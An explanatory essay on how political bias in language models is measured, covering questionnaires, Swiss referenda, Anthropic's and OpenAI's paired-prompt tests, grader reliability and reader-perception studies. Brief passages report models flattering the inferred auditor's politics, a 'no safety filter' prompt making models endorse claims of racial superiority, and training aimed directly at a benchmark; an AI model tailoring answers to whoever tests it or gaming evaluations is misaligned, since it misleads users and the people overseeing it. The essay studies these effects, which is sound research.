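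The choice of questionnaire items can determine the result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to make sure everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Many people hold both views, and a questionnaire that included only one of these items would misplace them too.

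The team presented each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and asked for a response in ten different ways. All but one of these let the model answer freely, and a classifier then marked the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements of one political side, let A, D and N be the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. Then

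bias towards that side = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

total bias = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2.

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias towards the left is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its bias towards the right is −0.2, and its total is −0.35. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on both sides and 0 in total, so it is no longer classed as left-wing or right-wing. But it gets the same total as a model that stays neutral throughout. Faulborn and colleagues accept this because they take an ideology to be a consistent set of ideas, and a model that argues for both sides doesn't have one.

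None of the 11 models scored clearly on the right, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 especially. The team also ranked the models by their scores on each questionnaire and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that both questionnaires put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. Ignoring ties, the two questionnaires put roughly one pair in seven in opposite orders on economics and one in five on culture.

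Their measure still depended on how they asked the question. One of Meta's base models scored as moderately left-wing when they asked it to give its opinion on a statement and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". Prompts that required an answer from 1 to 5 shifted scores more than the other prompts did, but in no consistent direction. The case for using survey questions is also incomplete, because decades of use show that people understand the World Values Survey but don't show that a model's answer means what a person's would.

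### Neutral text that moves the score

Kamal and colleagues tested whether the Political Compass measures political views by trying to change models' scores on it. They fine-tuned four small open models, training them a little further on eight datasets. There was one political and one neutral dataset for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. If the test is valid, training on political text might change a model's score, but training on neutral text should not.

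On the social axis, neutral text changed the score significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and political text did so in 13. On the economic axis, each kind of text changed it significantly in 11. Temperature and similar settings had almost no effect, but the wording of the prompt often had a large one. A second quiz, 8 Values, gave similar results.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the tests may not be valid for models, since reading mathematical formulae doesn't change anyone's politics. Their worry is reasonable, but another explanation is that further training of any kind may disturb habits a model acquired in post-training. The model might then also give users different political answers, in which case the test would be correctly detecting a change, though one with an odd cause. The study also counted how often scores changed, not in which direction, so it leaves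 open whether left-wing text pushes models to the left. Under either explanation, a shift in a model's score is poor evidence that somebody trained it on political material.

### Changing the language, the instructions and the asker

These effects also occur with careful prompts. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma and Qwen models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other details for each version of a model. Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions and the labels on the answers (letters or numbers) also affected scores. Telling a model that it was taking a political test usually moved it slightly towards the centre, probably because of the instruction more than the model itself.

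Telling the model to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter had a much larger effect. In the chat version, this moved social scores towards the authoritarian end by 0.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. The models became more willing to agree with any statement they were given, including claims about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states and, again, astrology.

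Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested the effect of language by giving the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 on the economic axis in English and −0.87 in French. The newer GPT-5.2 moved the other way, from −5.71 to −7.43. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 stayed within about a third of a point on that axis. So French doesn't consistently move models left or right, and adding a fixed number of points can't correct for language.

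A bad translation could have caused these differences, so the team made new Spanish and French versions with machine translation. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of items, 12 remained. Paraphrasing the propositions affected the results more. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the economic axis, but that difference disappeared when the propositions were reworded.

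Other researchers have found smaller effects. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, which put 239 voting-advice statements to six models in five Western European languages and found few significant differences. But Weeber's team had chosen those six from fifteen models because their answers were robust, so the result may not hold for models that are easily swayed.

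Scores also depend on what the prompt suggests about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment on six leading models with the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers asked the same questions with no introduction, after introducing themselves as a progressive Democrat, and after introducing themselves as a conservative Republican. The scores shifted with the stated identity. In the standard test, which has no introduction, models may therefore be partly adjusting their answers to the sort of person likely to give a chatbot a political test.

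*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that scores like these describe an interaction better than they describe a fixed property of the model. That seems right for the exact coordinates but less clearly so for the direction, since all five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested stayed on the economic left in all three languages, including GPT-3.5 in French.

### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss ballots

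The experiments so far change the details of a questionnaire. Barmettler instead compared a questionnaire with the real referenda that Swiss citizens vote on several times a year.

In the questionnaire half of the study, Barmettler put the 2023 Smartvote questions to 72 models in German and kept the 66 that answered enough of them. All 66 fell in a small area to the left of the average member of the National Council. Models from China and the West landed in about the same place, as did open and closed ones.

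For the other half, Barmettler tested nine flagship models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each vote, the models received text from the official booklet the government sends to voters, in German, French, Italian or Romansh, and had to answer only yes or no. The main comparison used only the short German summary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time in that condition, which left eight models.

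Swiss parties publish recommendations before each vote, so Barmettler could calculate how often each model voted with each party. If a model's agreement with the six main parties fell at every step from left to right, the correlation between a party's position and agreement would be −1. The average correlation for the eight models was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire. On the referenda it was +0.34, and agreement was typically highest with the centrist party, Die Mitte ("the Centre"). The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda. The correlation was higher on the referenda than on the questionnaire for all eight models, which would happen by chance only about once in 256 times if each model were equally likely to go either way.

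A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right on the ballot. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong more than half the time.

This is a failure of convergent validity, meaning that two tests intended to measure the same thing give different results. Either at least one of the tests measures political position poorly, or "political position" covers two things that don't necessarily vary together.

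Barmettler favours the latter. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that endorses progressive principles but tends to reject particular bills will agree with the left on a questionnaire and vote with the centre in a referendum. xAI's Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this account especially well, voting No on 94% and 83% of the referenda respectively. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. This looks like a general tendency to reject change, although with only 23 progressive and 17 conservative proposals, a modest political preference could easily go unnoticed.

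The language of the booklet made almost no difference to some models and a great deal to others.

| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes votes in German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

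Mistral's Romansh figure comes from only about 28 answers because the model refused the other questions, but the caution Barmettler found in this model was in its German and French answers. The models' answers in German and French don't differ in the way that German-speaking and French-speaking voters do, so the models don't seem to be imitating local opinion.

The mismatch between the two tests is based on only eight models. A correlation of −0.25 among so few is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55, so the questionnaire might still predict votes moderately well. The models also scored close together on the questionnaire, and small differences are hard to use for prediction. The shift in which parties the models agreed with is better supported than the claim that the two tests are unrelated.

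The tests differ in other ways besides how concrete they are. Smartvote offers four answers, while a referendum offers only two. Barmettler argues that reducing four answers to two lowers agreement but can't turn a preference for the left into one for the centre. Barmettler also concedes that the study can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, whereas the short summaries did not. Some Smartvote questions are also fairly concrete. Barmettler's own example, about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, could appear on a ballot as it stands.

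The models may also have been repeating remembered results, because their training data probably covered many of these votes. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result 98% of the time. Barmettler replies that remembering results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with, but it could. A model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those tend to be near the centre. Barmettler's better reply is that, for the models with known release dates, agreement with the results didn't fall significantly on votes held after release. But two of those models, Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A, had only eight such votes each, and both matched the results slightly less often on them.

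Finally, a one-word vote is also a forced choice, with all the drawbacks of that format. The study compares two artificial tasks, and neither shows what a model tells a Swiss voter who asks for help understanding a proposal. We also can't infer from a centrist record on Swiss ballots how the same models would vote on measures in California.

### Whether rankings survive

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that questionnaires measure something real. The researchers gave 26 models three online quizzes: the Political Compass, 8 Values and SapplyValues. All but one model landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. The economic scores from the three quizzes correlated at 0.91 or higher, so the quizzes show convergent validity on economics, at least with each other.

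The social scores agreed less well. The Political Compass's social axis is labelled libertarian to authoritarian, yet scores on it had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues measure of authority and a strong one (0.72) with the SapplyValues measure of cultural progressivism. A chatbot described as "libertarian" based on its Political Compass score may therefore be culturally progressive instead. The models' quiz positions also did not significantly predict the errors they made when rating the political slant of 1,063 news articles.

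Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether the scores were stable by giving seven of the models the same quizzes with ten differently worded introductions. They calculated eta-squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Depending on the axis, differences between models accounted for between 90% and 98% of the variation, and the wording of the introduction for between 0.4% and 1.7%.

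If that holds generally, comparisons between models could be sound even where absolute positions are not. For example, if the writers of the Political Compass had put its centre two points further left, every model would score two points further right. Some would get a different label, but their order would stay the same, so a researcher could tell which of two chatbots leans further left without settling where the centre is.

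However, the share of variation that a factor accounts for depends on how much the experimenters vary it. Sakhawat and colleagues varied the prompts very little, because the introductions all meant the same thing and the propositions never changed. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. In that study, system prompts designed to cover the whole ideological range accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while the choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the high figures are partly a product of the design. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's score is stable when prompts are reworded without changing their meaning and easy to move on purpose, though neither set of percentages describes language models in general.

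Changing the language is a harder test for rankings, because it changes the propositions themselves and the testers aren't trying to push the model in any direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models, which form ten pairs. When they switched from English to Spanish or French, four or five pairs swapped order, depending on the language and the axis. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five on economics in English, at −4.87, and the most left-wing in the official Spanish version, at −6.59. Some of the swaps mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English, so another run in English might also have reversed them.

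A large gap between two models' scores is more likely than a small one to hold across languages. In Sakhawat and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 scored −0.4 on the economic axis and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −6.5. Apart from GPT-3.5, no model in the Political Compass tests by Levy Yeyati and colleagues moved by more than about three points between languages, so a gap of six points would probably remain in another language. A gap of one point might not, so a newspaper in Buenos Aires that wanted to compare two such models would have to test them in Spanish.

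## Bias as unequal treatment of opposing requests

Tests of equal treatment compare a model's answers with each other instead of placing them on a political scale. By this definition, a model is biased if it serves one side's request better than the matching request from the other side. If a supporter of voting at 16 asks for an essay and gets five paragraphs full of evidence, while an opponent who asks for one gets three sentences and a warning, the model has treated them unequally, regardless of how it would answer the Political Compass test.

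Let q(x) be the quality of the help the model gives to request x, and let x′ be the mirror image of x. The model treats the pair unequally if

|q(x) − q(x′)| > t.

The reference point is a difference of zero, and t is the difference the tester is willing to overlook. Over n pairs, the tester can report two figures:

unequal share = (pairs where the left did better + pairs where the right did better) / n

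lean = (pairs where the left did better − pairs where the right did better) / n.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pairs of opposing requests. If it favours the left on 60 pairs and never favours the right, the unequal share (the percentage of pairs in which it favours either side) and the lean (the difference between the percentages favouring each side) are both 6%. If it favours each side on 30 pairs, the unequal share is still 6% but the lean is zero. People who complain about bias usually mean the lean, but Anthropic's published score is based on the unequal share.

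### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic compared paired prompts by hand until November 2025, when it automated the test and released the prompts with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The prompts cover 60 broad categories of American politics, such as abortion and police reform, divided into 150 topics. Each topic appears in nine types of task, with one prompt for each of two opposing positions, which makes 1,350 pairs. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence, telling a funny story and saying whether the model would support a policy.

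The model answers the two prompts separately. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and decides whether one is more helpful or the two are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes that accompany the prompts, defines helpfulness differently for each task. The grader judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality and craft, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy.

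The software reads the probability that the grader assigns to "similarly helpful" and passes the pair if that probability is above 0.5, so a pair at 51% counts the same as a pair at 99%. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass. A model that scores 95% has treated about 68 pairs unequally, and its score would be the same even if it favoured the same party in all 68.

A model that refuses every request also treats both sides alike, so Anthropic reports two more scores. One is the share of answers that are refusals. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusal if the model still does the task. The other is the share of answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives, for example with "however" or "although". Anthropic averages each score over the two answers in each pair, which hides some unequal treatment. A model that acknowledged opposing perspectives in every conservative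 essay and no liberal one would score 50%, the same as a model that did so in half of the essays on each side.

These are the 2025 results, all for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
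| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low setting |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | Not applicable |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal, which is sensible because chance alone could move each score by about a point. Llama 4 failed 34% of pairs, and refusals explain only some of those failures. It refused 9% of requests, more than any other model, but even if each refusal fell in a different pair, that would account for only 18% of pairs. So in at least 16% of pairs, it attempted both tasks and did one of them noticeably better.

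The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because their system prompts differed. Claude was tested with a system prompt that instructed it to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked and to avoid unsolicited opinions, which is close to what the test measures. GPT-5 was tested without a system prompt. Anthropic used system prompts where they were public, and acknowledges that they can appreciably change even-handedness. The gap of five or six points could therefore come from the models or from the system prompts.

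### Who grades the answers

Anthropic makes two of the six models, and it chose the definition, wrote the prompts and supplied the grader. A sceptic could reasonably worry that a Claude grader scores answers in Claude's style higher.

Anthropic replies that other graders gave similar results. On a sample of 250 prompts per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. In a similar exercise, two human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

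The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs are even-handed and two careless graders who passed nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 it was 0.55, which Anthropic calls moderate. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement implies that the graders would have agreed on about 82% of pairs if each had assigned its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Anthropic points out the imbalance and suggests agreement between people as a better comparison. But models may agree with each other more than people do just because they share a view of what good help looks like.

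Anthropic also compared the scores each grader gave the six models, and found a correlation of 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5's scores and GPT-5's. This is weak support for the exact figures. With only six models, the correlation depends heavily on the one that scored far below the rest. It also ignores the overall level of the scores, so two graders would correlate perfectly even if one scored every model ten points higher than the other.

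The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why the graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded neutral but said only that the issue was complex, or when both helped but one had much better evidence and structure. Claude marked such pairs as failing. Claude's stricter grading of these pairs fits the written rules better, but the two graders applied different standards for equal help despite having the same instructions.

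The choice of grader can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) applied Anthropic's style of grading to its own prompts, in 16 languages and with 11 models. Three graders from different developers judged the same pairs, and the share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. This 11-point spread is wider than the eight-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in Anthropic's table. The graders agreed on which topics produced the most unequal pairs and on which side did better. The team hasn't checked its grader against human judgement, so the finding about which side did better is more trustworthy than the percentages.

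None of this shows that Anthropic designed the test to favour Claude, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. But having outsiders grade answers by Anthropic's rules doesn't test whether those rules are right. Anthropic trains Claude towards the same definition of even-handedness that it tests for, so a model trained towards a different definition would start at a disadvantage, just as Claude might on a test based on that other definition. Outsiders could help more by reviewing the definition than by regrading the answers. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it is working with three outside groups, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics.

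### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI published its own test a month before Anthropic's, in October 2025, and it scores one answer at a time. The company took 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates and wrote five questions on each: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the border, the charged liberal question mentions "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5, in its reasoning version, then grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

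- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: echoing the user's political slant and making it stronger.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: stressing one perspective where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one.
- Political refusal: declining a political question without a valid reason.

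The grader combines these into a score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. A score of 0.1 doesn't mean that one answer in ten is biased, because it mixes how often bias occurs with how bad it is. (OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers show bias is a separate figure, and covers all conversations, most of them not about politics.)

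OpenAI also wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like. Even these score a little above zero, so their score is the practical reference point. If they scored 0.05, a model at 0.10 would be only 0.05 worse than the reference answers.

Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. This could be because the models go along more easily with liberal anger, or because OpenAI's liberal questions express more anger. Asking why the government pays for racism while "children literally die" is arguably a harder test than asking why it doesn't send the military to a border. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could ask people from both parties to rate how charged each question is and then compare questions with equal ratings.

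The stronger effect also doesn't show which way the models moved, since a model could lose points on a charged liberal question by agreeing too warmly or by belittling the user. Agreement is more likely, because OpenAI found that models rarely invalidated the user and that their most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

### Behaviour that one test counts and the other misses

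A model might tell everyone who asks, "I think 16-year-olds should vote in local elections but not national ones." Under OpenAI's rules, this is personal political expression, however moderate the opinion. It wouldn't affect Anthropic's even-handedness score as long as supporters and opponents got equally good answers. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid volunteering opinions, but this score doesn't measure that.

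A model could write excellent essays for both sides but pick the Democratic position whenever a user asks it to choose. It would pass the essay pairs in Anthropic's test. It may well pass the test's "would you support…" questions too, because the grader compares how well the model answered them, and a "yes" and a "no" can each come with four good reasons. OpenAI's grader would count each choice that the model presented as its own opinion, but it would give the same score to a model that picked Democratic positions half the time and Republican ones the other half.

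| What the model does | Anthropic's even-handedness score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| States centrist opinions as its own | Usually passes | Counts as bias |
| Helps both sides but always chooses the same one | Usually passes | Counts as bias, but not as one-sided |
| Writes better persuasive essays for one side | Fails | Usually passes, because the user asked for one side |
| Amplifies the slant of whoever is asking | Passes if it does so equally well for both | Counts as bias |

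To detect a constant preference, a test must ask the model to choose many times and record which side it picks, as the questionnaires and ballots in the previous section do. Those tests have faults, but they can measure a constant preference, which neither company's headline score does.

A model could help both sides well but always recommend the same one. How much this matters depends on how often people ask a model to choose. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample, about one in 200 US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and people asked whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests, so such a bias could have more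 influence there than in a race for governor.

### Pairs that mirror each other and pairs that don't

Comparing a model's responses to opposing requests as a test of bias assumes that the two requests are equally easy to fulfil. "Argue for raising the top rate of income tax by three points" and "argue for cutting it by three points" are about equally easy. Politicians propose both, economists have written in support of each, and a model can write either essay without inventing anything. If one essay is much better, the model is the likely cause. If the second request were instead to argue for abolishing income tax, a weaker essay might only show that the case is harder to make.

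Asking a model to argue for a true claim and for its denial is not a fair test of bias. A model could write equally convincing essays for "the climate has warmed since 1900" and "the climate has not warmed since 1900" only by making up evidence for the false claim or leaving out evidence for the true one.

Equal treatment is harder to judge when the requests concern two different politicians. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 50 pairs of people and ideas that they consider counterparts in American politics, including Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They ask a model to praise and criticise both members of each pair, then check whether the framing is consistent.

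Suppose a model writes a harsher criticism of Reagan than of Obama. Prosecutors charged several of Reagan's officials over the Iran–Contra affair, and Obama's presidency had no close equivalent, so mentioning criminal charges only in the Reagan essay may simply be accurate. But federal debt rose steeply under both presidents. If the model blames Reagan for the debt and leaves it out of the essay on Obama, it has applied a double standard. A grader can't tell a factual difference from a double standard by comparing the overall harshness of the essays, and has to check whether the model applied each standard to both presidents.

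A cleaner method is to invent a senator, describe a voting record and a scandal, and change only the party between the two prompts. Any difference in the answers then comes from the party label or from chance. But people ask chatbots about real politicians, and a model that treats an invented senator fairly may still treat a famous one unfairly.

The main example in Phan and colleagues' paper pairs Islam with Christianity. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise each, it gave a long list of harms for Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms of certain laws and movements. Someone who thinks all religions should be open to the same criticism will call this a double standard. Someone else might reply that Muslims are a small minority in the United States and that sweeping attacks on them carry more risk. In Egypt, where Christians are the minority,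 the same argument would favour the opposite treatment. The two people disagree about whether the requests are equivalent, and no grader can settle that by reading the answers.

Small differences in wording can also make the comparison between paired requests unfair. In the test by Amayuelas and colleagues, the grader found 14.5% of pairs unequal, and the request in favour of a position did better 11.5 times as often as the request against it. But the prompts in favour included phrases such as "advocating for" and "promoting", while the prompts against included "questioning" and "critical of". A model that followed these instructions exactly would write a milder text against the position than in favour of it.

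However, wording can't easily explain the rest of the pattern. All 14 topics used the same words, but only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. The pro side of those three topics supported gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, which Americans would mostly call left-wing. Models also refused con requests 2.86 times as often as pro requests, although three of the eleven models accounted for most of those refusals. This is fairly good evidence of a lean on three topics, and a single average over all topics would hide much of it.

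The same study compares a model's neutral texts with the texts it writes for and against a position. The researchers asked each model for all three kinds of text, then trained a classifier to place the neutral texts between the other two. The language of the prompt affected where the neutral texts fell more than the choice of model did, accounting for 62% of the systematic variation compared with 12% for the model. Most of the total variation, though, came from how the researchers worded the request. No language was consistently closer to one side, so a company can't test a model in English and apply a fixed correction for Thai.

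### Scores in 2026

The scores of Anthropic's models have risen close to the maximum. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The September system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave results for the same set of 1,350 pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. This means about 23 unequal pairs instead of 69. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something.

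In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find how many pairs of prompts Anthropic used, what graded them, or a margin of error. It ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts with a grader from outside Anthropic, and the two Claude models it tested passed 34 to 36 of them. This result is reassuring, but 36 pairs are far too few to distinguish a model that scores 99% from one that scores 92%. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so these figures no longer describe its newest models.

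The rise from 94% for Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to 99% may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic routinely updates its tests, which changes older models' scores from one system card to the next. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is more reliable because both figures come from the same card. But scores are now close to the maximum, and when two people disagree about 15% of pairs, the difference between 98% and 99% has little practical meaning.

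In 2026, Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public prompts on other companies' models, alongside their own test. In their test, Sentiment Consistency measures how similarly two answers are framed. A grader reads both answers, looks for 38 techniques, such as cherry-picking facts or adding caveats to one side only, and marks the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. The score is the average of these marks, given as a percentage. Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly the model does what the user asked.

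| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after extra training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 scores 90% on Anthropic's test and 38% on Sentiment Consistency. The first figure is a share of pairs and the second is an average mark, so they aren't directly comparable. Some of the gap also comes from Sentiment Consistency being stricter. Anthropic warned in 2025 that fewer pairs will pass when a grader compares more features, and the Sentiment Consistency grader looks for 38 techniques, so it will usually find one. Its pairs are also harder to match. Grok's score falls from 96% to 53%, but the two figures are for different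 versions, and a different system prompt or grader could account for part of the change.

Phan and colleagues use two measures because a model can score well on either one alone and still serve users badly. A model that hedges everything will look balanced but help nobody, and one that enthusiastically adopts every user's framing will look helpful while misleading both sides. Despite its name, their second measure doesn't measure consistency, because it averages the helpfulness of single answers. A model that fully helped the left and half-helped the right would score 75%, the same as a model that gave everyone three-quarters of the help they wanted.

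The last row of the table shows how easily a developer can raise these scores. The team used about 1,000 training prompts to raise a small Qwen model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%, above every large commercial model they tried. Their prompts differed substantially from Anthropic's, so the model probably learned something general about treating two sides alike. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training more directly for the test, with 3,240 new pairs generated from Anthropic's 60 categories and nine types of task. A high score after that kind of training is weaker evidence of how a model will treat requests very different from those in the test. Testers can check how it treats such requests by writing new pairs on new topics and keeping them private until the model is finished.

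## Bias as slant that people see in the answers

In the tests described so far, a formula or a grader with written rules decides whether an answer favours one side. A tester can also ask members of the public to judge the answer. By this standard, an answer is slanted if readers judge it to be, and a model is biased if readers keep seeing its answers lean the same way.

Suppose each reader marks an answer as favouring Democrats, favouring Republicans or favouring neither. The model's perceived slant is then

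perceived slant = (marks for "favours Republicans" − marks for "favours Democrats") / all marks.

The scale runs from −1 to +1, with zero as the reference point. The tester doesn't have to define the political centre, because readers bring their own idea of it. But the result depends on which readers the tester chooses. All the readers and issues in this section are American.

The average can also hide disagreement. A score of −0.17 could mean that 17% of marks were "Democrats" and the rest were "neither", or that 50% were "Democrats" and 33% were "Republicans". Most readers see no slant in the first case, while in the second five out of six see one but disagree about its direction.

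### What 10,007 Americans saw

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes two of the questions. One asks whether the United States should "enact additional tariffs on foreign goods or not", and the other whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is. Both offer two choices, so the wage question, for example, leaves out people who want a small rise or no minimum wage.

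Readers compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that readers said which of the two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 per person and 250 for each combination of model and question.

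Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw almost every model's answer that way. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. xAI's models ranked second, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes them as an alternative to "woke" AI.

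Fox Business reports that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, and that readers saw it as favouring Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. The article gives an average of −0.02 for an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which readers saw as favouring Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither party on 21. Harrison reports that the models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so Fox Business slightly overstates the result when it opens by saying that all major models show a left-wing bias.

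Readers saw almost no slant in the answers of one version of Gemini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had an economic score of −6.5 on the Political Compass. The versions and topics differed, but the two results would be compatible even without those differences, because a model that picks left-wing options when it has to choose may still write balanced paragraphs when it doesn't.

Answers about the death penalty show what readers were responding to. Hall regards it as a topic on which people can agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. An answer from an Alibaba model argued for abolition on the grounds that execution gives nobody a second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this as left-leaning. They saw an answer from a Google model as neutral. It gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

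People usually find it easier to compare two texts than to rate one on its own, but showing answers in pairs can affect the ratings. If nearly every answer opposes the death penalty, one that mildly supports it may look more right-wing than it would alone. Paired ratings are therefore probably more reliable for ranking models than for locating the neutral point on the scale.

### Asking the model to be neutral

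Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, thought they were better, and said they would be more likely to use the model. The Polarization Research Lab found that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. The new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides".

That list of words is a little worrying because a model could write "this is a complex issue requiring careful consideration" and then make the same one-sided case as before. Google's answer on the death penalty did contain arguments from both sides, so the instruction can coincide with a real change of content. But the study's overall result doesn't separate the effect of extra arguments from the effect of a softer tone.

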